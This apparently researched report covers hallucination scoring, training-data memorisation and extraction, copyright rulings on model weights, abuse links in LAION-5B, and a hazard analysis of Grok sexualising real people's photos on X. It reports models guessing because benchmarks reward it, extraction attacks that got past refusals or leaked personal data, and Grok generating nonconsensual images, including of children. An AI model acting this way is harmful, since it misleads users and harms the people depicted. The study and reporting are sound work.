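Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake, where t is how sure the model should be before it answers. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). The guess now scores an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6 points, so "I don't know" is the better answer. A model that is 75% sure breaks even on average, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 is zero, and one that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.2 points by answering.

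OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table score the same results with different penalties for wrong answers.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no charge for mistakes | 22 | 24 |
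| Points if a mistake costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points if a mistake costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. With either penalty for wrong answers, a program that always printed "I don't know" would score higher than both models, though neither had been told that wrong answers would be penalized.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how stating the scoring rule in the prompt changes a model's answers. They reported the results in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper. Without any instruction about scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. When the prompt said that only right answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, the same model, with unchanged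 weights, left just 1.5% unanswered. Its share of right answers rose to 21.8%, but its share of wrong answers more than tripled, to 76.7%.

A language model can withhold an answer by writing "I don't know". *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that it has no mechanism for withholding an answer, because it must always produce a next token, and so incentives can change the style of what it writes but can't stop it from fabricating. But "I don't know" is also made of tokens, and GPT-5-mini had some ability to tell when to use them. Of the answers it gave without being told to guess, 43% were right, compared with only about 9% of the extra answers it gave when told to guess. If it had been withholding answers at random, the two figures would have been about the same.

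### Why the remedy is socio-technical

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, or standard tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that saying "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors would get 5 or 6.

Developers have long known how to reduce hallucinations, but the methods can lower a model's score. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple one on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and replied "I don't know" if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but lowered their accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. When the scoring deducted one point for each wrong answer, the check improved every model's score. A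 company that judged its models by accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the check out. The experiment doesn't show that any company has done so, and the paper offers little direct evidence of how developers make these choices.

Kalai and colleagues call their remedy "socio-technical" because it requires the people who run influential leaderboards to adopt the new scoring formula. A separate hallucination test won't help much if hundreds of better-known tests still reward guessing. Much also depends on how people use a test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a good model should answer as many questions as possible correctly while minimizing wrong answers, but developers often report accuracy alone.

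Someone also has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer, which should depend on the harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They don't think the field could agree on one penalty for every use, so they propose "open rubrics", which state the penalty in the question. A model can then guess freely in a quiz and hold back when the penalty is high.

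The *Nature* paper reports two weaknesses of open rubrics. First, people who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, so a model could do well on these tests and still guess in ordinary use. Second, even when told they would lose 3 or 9 points for a mistake, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

A stricter scoring rule also misses misleading statements that a grader can't mark as false. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that regulators and testers view hallucination too narrowly, since fluent and persuasive text can distort a subject and still pass an accuracy check. The true but misleading vaccine stories mentioned earlier would score full marks. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, which is that their framework treats trivial and dangerous errors alike.

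### Error rates at the end of 2026

Some testers now penalise mistakes. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. The benchmark counted towards the 2026 versions of the firm's headline model ranking, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues had asked for. The firm's version of a legal benchmark now gives no credit to work that contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

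Hallucination benchmarks have also received more attention. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, they had "struggled to gain traction". The next edition, *AI Index Report 2026*, includes AA-Omniscience in its chapter on responsible AI.

In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting had the best net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Earlier in the year, the best accuracy was 57%, and the firm has since made the test harder by removing questions that most models could answer.

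The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 12% of all questions, so its rate is about 57%. It has the best net score, but when it lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not. A low rate doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model can achieve one by refusing nearly everything. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

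Models sometimes get even easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Humanity's First Exam, a new Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4%. One-off facts probably explain few of the remaining failures, since a model that is right on some attempts and wrong on others has usually learned something about the answer.

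### Separating ignorance from guessing

The definition of the hallucination rate lets analysts split any error rate into two factors. The share of wrong answers equals the share of questions the model fails to get right, multiplied by the share of those it answers anyway.

| Model and test | Not answered correctly | Of those, answered wrongly | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 76% | 99% | 75% |
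| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 78% | 33% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience | 21% | 57% | 12% |

The two OpenAI models answered correctly about equally often. Their error rates differ almost entirely because one abstained less often than the other.

The first factor depends mainly on the data and how well the model has learned from them. Changing the scoring rule can't supply a birthday that the training data never mentioned, though a product can look it up with a search tool. The theorem implies that pretraining alone will also make the second factor high, because a calibrated model fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible answers unless its data contain many examples of people admitting ignorance. Post-training can lower the second factor, depending on what benchmarks and users' ratings reward. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess is still rewarded more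 than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

An analyst who studied only the model could measure both factors but might mistake the second for a fixed limit of the technology. The scoring rules alone would be enough to predict that models would guess, but not that they would get obscure birthdays wrong and rarely get capital cities wrong.

The second factor doesn't depend on rewards alone, because a model may also fail to recognise that it doesn't know. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of ability and poor incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. It tries to separate them by comparing requests about obscure but real material with requests that have no answer. The model should be about equally unable to supply the facts in both cases, but an honest reply would differ between them.

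A simpler check is to ask a model the same questions twice, once with no penalty for wrong answers and once with a heavy one. If the penalty removes most of the wrong answers and few of the right ones, the model could distinguish them and had been guessing. If it removes both in equal proportion, the model can't distinguish them, and a new scoring rule would make it answer fewer questions without making its answers more reliable.

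## What models keep of their training data

A model has to guess a birthday it never learned, but it can also reproduce part of its training data almost exactly, whether that is a novel, a song or a stranger's photograph. Researchers call this memorisation. For image generators, the mathematics suggests that the training data are still in the weights, because a diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could produce only its training images. People who say that weights are "only numbers" often mean that the data are no longer there.

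### A perfect denoiser would only copy

In the training described earlier, a noisy picture z is the original picture x multiplied by a number a, plus random noise multiplied by s, so estimating the noise amounts to estimating x. Several pictures could have led to the same z. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average of those pictures, each weighted by how likely it is to be the original. For a training set of n pictures, all used equally often, the ideal denoiser is therefore:

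**D(z) = Σ_i w_i x_i, where w_i = exp(−‖z − a x_i‖² / 2s²) ÷ Σ_j exp(−‖z − a x_j‖² / 2s²)**

The term ‖z − a x_i‖² is the sum, over all colour values, of the squared differences between the noisy picture z and training picture x_i scaled by a. The weights w_i, which are not network weights, come from the same softmax formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. Here the score measures how close each scaled training picture is to the noisy one.

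Suppose the training set has two one-pixel pictures, a light one with brightness 0.8 and a dark one with brightness 0.2. With a = 0.8, s = 0.6 and a noisy pixel of 0.34, the squared differences are 0.09 for the light picture and 0.0324 for the dark one. Dividing each by 0.72, negating the result and taking the exponential gives 0.88 and 0.96, so the light picture gets 48% of the weight and the dark one 52%. The estimate is 0.49, a grey that neither picture contains. The program then combines this estimate with a smaller amount of the estimated noise and repeats the calculation.

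| Noise level s | Noisy pixel | Weight on light picture | Weight on dark picture | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 48% | 52% | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 40% | 60% | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 6% | 94% | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0% | 100% | 0.20 |

The grey pixel has turned into the dark picture, and a brighter starting pixel would have turned into the light one. In real pictures, the differences add up over thousands of colour values, so one training picture gets nearly all the weight much earlier.

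*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) concludes that a diffusion model that fit its training objective perfectly would, in theory, copy its training images. The best image generators mostly produce new pictures, which they can do only because their fit is imperfect.

### Why real models make new pictures

In 2024 Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on photographs of faces, with no photograph shared between the two networks. When the training sets were small, each network reproduced faces from its own set. When each set had 100,000 photographs, the two networks produced almost the same new face from the same starting noise, so both had evidently learned about faces in general.

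Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out what kind of shortfall produces new pictures. Because convolutional networks process an image through small windows, Kamb and Ganguli looked for the best possible denoiser that estimates each pixel only from the patch around it and applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Its output is again a weighted average, but of patches from the training images instead of whole images. One corner of a new picture can follow one training image and the next corner another, so the result is a mosaic whose pieces roughly agree where they meet.

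They then compared the formula's pictures with those that trained networks produced from the same starting noise. On four standard collections of small images, the median r², a measure of fit that is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.94 and 0.96. The theory also explains the extra arms and legs in many AI pictures, since the formula calculates each patch without considering whether a distant one contains a leg. For networks with attention, which connects distant parts of an image, the fit fell to about 0.77 on the one collection they tried.

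This is a success for the mathematical view, but the formula's main input is the training set. Kamb and Ganguli needed the training images to predict a network's pictures, but hardly had to refer to its weights.

Researchers still disagree about why image diffusion models rely on nearby pixels. *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics* (2025) attributes this to the training photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, rather than to the design of the network. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues found that models learn to make good new pictures early in training and start to copy training images only later, after a delay proportional to the number of those images. A developer with a large collection can therefore stop training well before copying starts, although a picture that appears a hundred times in the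 collection is trained on a hundred times as often.

### Getting photographs back out

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for training images that Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download, would reproduce. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data, 175 million pictures in all. They then searched for captions that kept producing nearly the same picture.

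The details in the pictures must have come from the model's weights. Each of the 500 pictures started from different noise, so the noise can't explain why they came out the same, and a caption of a few words can't specify every pixel. In one case, the prompt was only a woman's name, and the model returned the photograph of her from its training set, with slight differences in quality.

Carlini and colleagues found 94 copies by automatically comparing generated images with the training images, and checking by eye brought the total to 109. More than half showed a recognisable person. Most of the originals appeared at least 100 times in the training data. About one in 3,200 captions produced a copy, even though these captions were chosen because copying was likely, so someone using the program normally would seldom have seen one.

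Removing duplicates doesn't completely solve the problem. The researchers tested Google's Imagen on 500 unusual images, and it reproduced three that had occurred only once in its data. They also trained their own models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny pictures, and recovered 1,280 of them. After removing duplicates and retraining, they still recovered 986. Differential privacy would put a mathematical limit on how much any one picture can influence the weights, but training failed when they tried it.

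Later researchers tried to remove memorised pictures from finished models. *Finding NeMo* (2024) located a few neurons in Stable Diffusion that seemed responsible for particular copies and showed that switching them off stopped the copying. *Finding Dori* (2025) recovered copies after such repairs by slightly changing the numbers that represent the prompt. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) also links memorisation to these numbers, which come from a separate text-reading network called CLIP. A tester therefore can't conclude that a memorised picture has been removed from the model just because its original caption now produces a new one.

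### Reading a book off the weights

Anyone with a language model's weights can calculate the probability that it will produce a given passage by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens, without generating millions of samples. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) did this for books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved a few characters along and repeated the test until they reached the end.

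A high result is hard to explain by luck. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 30%, which would be high for ordinary prose, the chance of getting 50 in a row would be about one in 10^26. To have a 50% chance of producing the whole passage, the model has to give each token a probability of 98.6% on average.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached that level for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book, while an earlier Llama model of similar size managed about 4%. The final results cover 200 books and 14 models. Even the largest models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. An average over all books would not show this variation. Llama 3.1 70B could produce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from only the first line of its first chapter, but it had memorised about 0.1% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard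 Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

The calculation also requires the text of the books, which Cooper and colleagues had from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training. Without a text to compare against, an analyst can see that a model assigns very high probability to its next 50 tokens but can't tell whether they come from a novel or a standard software licence.

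*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tests commercial products rather than model weights. The researchers gave four models the beginning of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 77% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards. They recovered almost 96% of a book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after using a technique that defeated its refusals. GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts, and they recovered only 4% before it refused to continue.

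These figures come from older models, each tested with different settings, and don't rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 might have memorised as much of the book as Claude and refused more firmly to reproduce it. Someone with access only to the product can't easily tell whether it did, but a company worried about a safeguard failing or its weights being stolen needs to know.

### Two judgments in one week

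In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled on whether a model's weights could count as a copy of someone's work. Their answers appear to contradict each other, but the judges considered different evidence.

The picture agency Getty Images brought the London case against Stability AI, the company behind later versions of Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided it on 4 November.

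Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, but it continued with a claim about imports. Under the British copyright act, an imported article is an "infringing copy" if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright (Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). Getty argued that nobody could have made the weights without copying its photographs onto servers, so the weights were infringing copies whether or not they still held any photographs.

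In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Smith (2025) accepted that something intangible, such as a file in the cloud, can be an infringing copy, but held that it must have contained a copy at some point. She relied on a 2004 case about games consoles, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held part of a game. She found that the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

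An expert witness had told the court that the weights of the early versions took up 3.44 gigabytes, while the images in LAION-5B, the source of the training pictures, took up about 220 terabytes. That is 64,000 times as much, and it leaves less than one byte of weights per picture. The model is therefore too small to hold all the pictures, but it could still hold some. Two hundred pictures, compressed to 50 kilobytes each, would fit into 0.3% of the file.

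In Getty Images v Stability AI, the judge, Joanna Smith, recorded that the experts on both sides agreed Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images. But Getty didn't claim that the model had memorised any of its works, and there was no evidence that it had. Her ruling therefore doesn't settle what would happen if a photographer could get the model to reproduce a particular photograph.

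The weights had also kept Getty's watermark. Early versions of Stable Diffusion often put watermarks on their pictures because they had learned from watermarked images, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. Getty won part of its trade mark claim on this ground. A model readily learns a watermark that appears on thousands of photographs, even when it memorises none of the photographs.

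GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI in Munich over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November the Regional Court compared the outputs with the training data and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be chance. It concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics in reproducible form. European law covers copies made by any means and in any form, so the court considered it irrelevant that these were stored as probability values (PwC's *LG München* summarises the reasoning). The court found infringement in both the model and its outputs (TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*), and it held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs.

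The nine lyrics might also have passed Smith's test, since she asked whether the weights had ever contained a copy and the Munich court found that they did. The deeper disagreement is over what "contain" means. Smith cited the experts' agreement that weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of billions of images. A JPEG file doesn't directly store pixel values either. It stores the strengths of a set of wave patterns, from which a program recalculates the pixels. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model which has memorised a work contains a copy of it in much the same sense. Memorisation is more troublesome for a safety analyst, though, because nobody intended to put the picture in the model and nobody has a list of what else it holds.

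Both judgments were appealed. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point novel and important, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). That appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno, as laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026).

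The EU's highest court may settle part of the question in C-250/25, a Hungarian case about Google's chatbot and news articles. The Munich judges referred to this case, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*).

### Private data

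Copyright owners at least know what they have published, but people usually don't know when their personal details are in training data. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever sometimes made it stop repeating the word and produce passages of its training data, including names, telephone numbers and email addresses. After it stopped, it reproduced training text about 150 times as often as in normal use. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200.

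Post-training had made ChatGPT tend to answer like an assistant, but it had not removed the model's ability to recite passages from its training data. A tester would probably have seen no sign of this ability in a thousand ordinary conversations. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers had to assemble nine terabytes of web text and search it for matches to confirm that the passages were copies.

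Even a confirmed match doesn't show whether the information was private. The same telephone number might come from a plumber's advertisement or a leaked customer list. In 2022 an artist known as Lapine found two photographs of her face in LAION-5B. Her doctor had taken them in 2013, and she had agreed to their use only in her medical file. Nobody showed that any model had memorised them. No study of the weights could have revealed the breach of confidence, because it happened before anyone trained a model on the pictures.

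### What LAION-5B contained

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in March 2022. Smith describes it as a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. Software compiled the list from an archive of the web, keeping images whose captions seemed to fit. Developers then downloaded the images. There were too many for anyone to look at more than a tiny fraction of them.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's list included links to child sexual abuse material. Without viewing the images, his team used LAION's automatic safety scores to pick out suspicious entries, then had specialist services compare the pictures' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. Child-protection experts in Canada checked the results. The team found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.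 The true number was probably higher, since many links no longer worked and fingerprint matching mainly detects images that investigators already know about.

The suspected items made up about one entry in 1.8 million. Someone who inspected 100,000 entries at random would have had roughly a 5% chance of finding any. Thiel found them because he knew how LAION had built the list and what its scores meant.

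LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it released a new version after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. At about the same time, the company Runway took down its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel had recommended withdrawing models derived from that version unless they had safeguards. Neither step changed the weights that people had already downloaded. Smith noted in December 2025 that all the model versions in the Getty case had been retired, but retiring a model doesn't delete it from other people's computers.

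Cleaning the data is necessary, but it can't guarantee that a model won't produce child sexual abuse material. A model that makes new pictures from parts of old ones can combine lawful pictures of children with lawful adult pornography. Thiel therefore advised developers not to train one model on both. People can also use an image generator harmfully even if it hasn't memorised any images, as Grok's image editing on X later showed.

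Investigators usually find out what a model can do by testing it, but in many countries a test that produced abuse imagery would be a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed allowing authorised organisations to run such tests. Where these tests are illegal, investigators have to rely more on records of the training data.

Records of training data are often incomplete. A list of links shows where images were when the list was made, but some of those pages have since changed or disappeared. In the Getty case, Stability accepted that it had used at least some of Getty's images, but the two sides disputed whether the court should determine how many. Stability said the number depended on the starting dataset and the filters applied in each training run. The weights file doesn't include the dataset or the filters.

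## Grok's image editing on X, examined as a hazard analysis

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. Grok has a public account on X, so anyone could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the result would appear as a public post.

### From the launch to the restrictions

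On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Interest surged two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Many users then asked Grok's account to undress women and children in photographs or pose them sexually, according to a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Some of the women were actresses or musicians, and others seemed to be ordinary users. The Guardian reported that people coached one another on prompts and posted requests under women's selfies.

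X first put the responsibility on its users, warning in a statement that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (quoted in Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards". On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, which significantly cut the number of pictures. On 14 January it said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

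After that, Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted such pictures.

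### Counting the pictures

Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. Three organisations estimated how many were sexualised. The New York Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by eye. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, scaled up the result from a random sample of 20,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers an earlier set of images.

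| Study | Images examined | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire | None given |
| New York Times | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million |
| CCDH, all people | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised | 3.0 million |
| CCDH, likely children | 20,000 | 0.5% were sexualised | 23,338 |

The studies' findings are closer than their percentages make them look. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire, which is close to the New York Times figure. CCDH reported a higher share partly because it also counted men and children.

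The figure for children is the least certain because it is based on 101 pictures in the sample (counts from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Sampling error alone means the true total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error.

None of these totals measures how many pictures were made without consent. CCDH's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so it would have covered consensual images such as Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. The best evidence on consent is a researcher's sample of about 500 posts, reported by The Guardian. Nearly three-quarters of those posts were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors.

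### Eleven months of investigations

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The investigation doesn't include xAI. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explains that the law limits what Ofcom can do about illegal images that a standalone chatbot creates. Ofcom can examine whether X dealt with the risk of such images spreading on its network.

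In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age. This fault was unrelated to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. Ofcom has made no findings about the Grok pictures and says it aims to publish another update this year.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the case will examine whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before deploying them. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reported that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned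 Grok as a risk. Authorities in India, Malaysia, Brazil and California also opened inquiries.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December. It covers realistic images of a person's "intimate parts" or of "sexually explicit activities" without that person's explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Many of the January pictures showed women in bikinis, which the ban may not cover.

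### Losses, hazards and controllers

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, has four stages. Analysts list the losses and hazards, map who controls what, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out why someone or something might give them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to AI.

For Grok on X, the most obvious losses are harm to the people in the pictures and the sexual exploitation of children. A third is the loss of useful, lawful image editing, which belongs on the list because otherwise the safest design would be one that refused everything. These losses can arise from four hazards:

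- **H1:** Grok produces a sexualised picture of an identifiable person who has not agreed to it, or of any child.
- **H2:** X shows such a picture to other people.
- **H3:** X keeps the picture available after someone has reported it.
- **H4:** Grok refuses a harmless edit.

The second stage is to map the control structure. A controller gives commands to something and receives feedback from it, as a thermostat switches a boiler on and reads the room's temperature. Outsiders can work out the main parts of Grok's control structure from public accounts, but not the details of xAI's filters.

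| Controller | Commands it can give | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produce the edit or refuse | What the request asks for and what the photograph shows |
| Filters | Block a request or a finished picture | Examples of what got through |
| Reply feature | Post the picture publicly | Whose photograph it is |
| Moderators | Remove posts and suspend accounts | Complaints |
| Managers and safety staff | Release, advertise or restrict a feature | Test results, complaints and usage figures |
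| Regulators | Demand risk assessments and impose fines | Company reports, audits and outside research |

The map points to missing feedback. Usage figures clearly reached X's managers quickly, because on 6 January the head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the pictures. Information about harm reached them less easily. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team supposedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. In one of its risk reports, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

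Regulators lacked feedback too. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, X's reports left Grok out, and X blocked research into AI-generated sexual images on its network. Ofcom had to get its own information. It planned an audit for February and March in which its researchers would use X and Grok through Ofcom-controlled accounts (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

### Commands that could be unsafe

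In the third stage, analysts ask whether each command could cause a hazard if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. They don't yet have to show that any of these things happened.

| Command | How it could be unsafe | Type | Hazard | Where to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses an edit | It doesn't refuse to undress a woman in a photograph | Not given | H1 | Weights |
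| Filter blocks a request | It lets "leotard" through because its rule covers only bikinis | Not given | H1 | Product |
| Filter blocks a request | It stops someone from brightening a family beach photograph | Given | H4 | Product |
| Reply feature posts a picture | It puts a sexualised edit under the woman's own photograph | Given | H2 | Product |
| Managers release the feature | They do so before anyone has assessed the risks | Wrong order | H1, H2 | Product |
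| Managers restrict the feature | They act eight days after the surge begins | Too late | H1, H2 | Product |
| X keeps a post online | It leaves a sexualised picture up for days after a complaint | Too long | H3 | Product |

Some of these rows match the record closely. X introduced its first restriction eight days after Musk's posts. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and people with a direct link could still open images from some posts that X had removed. The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks before the launch.

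The leotard request is harder to classify. An outsider can see that it succeeded where a request for a bikini failed, but can't tell whether xAI had retrained the model, added a filter or changed its standing instructions. The repair might therefore belong in a different row from the fault.

Only one of the seven rows concerns the image model's weights, but it matters more than that count suggests. If the model reliably refused to make sexualised pictures of real people, there would be none for the reply feature to post or for moderators to remove.

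### One row from loss to remedy

The last stage is to find out why an unsafe command might occur. The reply feature is a good example because the remedy uses information X already has.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | A woman is humiliated and harassed because of a picture |
| Hazard | X shows other people a sexualised picture of her that she has not agreed to |
| Safety constraint | X must not publish an edit of a person's photograph without that person's agreement |
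| Command | The reply feature posts the edited picture |
| Unsafe command | It posts an edit that somebody else requested |
| Scenario | The feature publishes pictures automatically, as it does text, without comparing the account that asked with the account that posted the photograph |
| Remedy | X compares the two accounts and, if they differ, asks the owner of the photograph before publishing |

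The model can't determine whether someone consented to an edit, but X has a record of which account posted the photograph and which one requested the change. Those records are imperfect evidence of consent, but they would have been enough to stop strangers from posting undressed versions of women's selfies under the originals.

People could get round this remedy by saving the photograph and posting it from their own accounts. An analyst would record that as another scenario and might propose comparing new uploads with photographs already on X. The remedy also does not prevent H1 if the person who asked for the picture still receives it privately and can share it elsewhere.

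Other rows need different remedies. If managers were slow to act because they watched engagement more closely than complaints, a filter won't help. They could agree before launch that the feature will switch off automatically after a set number of complaints, with a named executive responsible for switching it back on.

### Evidence that the method works

This analysis was done after the system failed, when faults are easy to find. A fairer test of STPA is whether it reveals problems in advance.

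*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at hazard analysis of image generators. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated these models. They then examined how developers prepare training data, how developers combine a model with filters, and how a film-maker might use the finished product, applying both STPA and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) at each stage. In FMEA, the older method, analysts list the ways each step could fail, score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. A filter failure that scored 8, 5 and 6, for instance, would get a priority of 240.

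Rismani and colleagues found more than 50 potential failures and hazards without any details of the model. Some were well known, including sexual images made without consent, but the researchers had not seen others discussed before. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English captions could also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, so the model would never learn them.

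STPA was better than FMEA at finding problems between teams. In one example, the staff responsible for safety tell the product team too late which data to filter. In another, the product team adjusts the model without seeing what the output filter catches, so it can't tell that its settings are wrong. The list also included a product launching before its new prompt filters are ready, which resembles the Grok episode. This one match is weak evidence of foresight, because a long list of possible failures will usually contain something that fits a later scandal.

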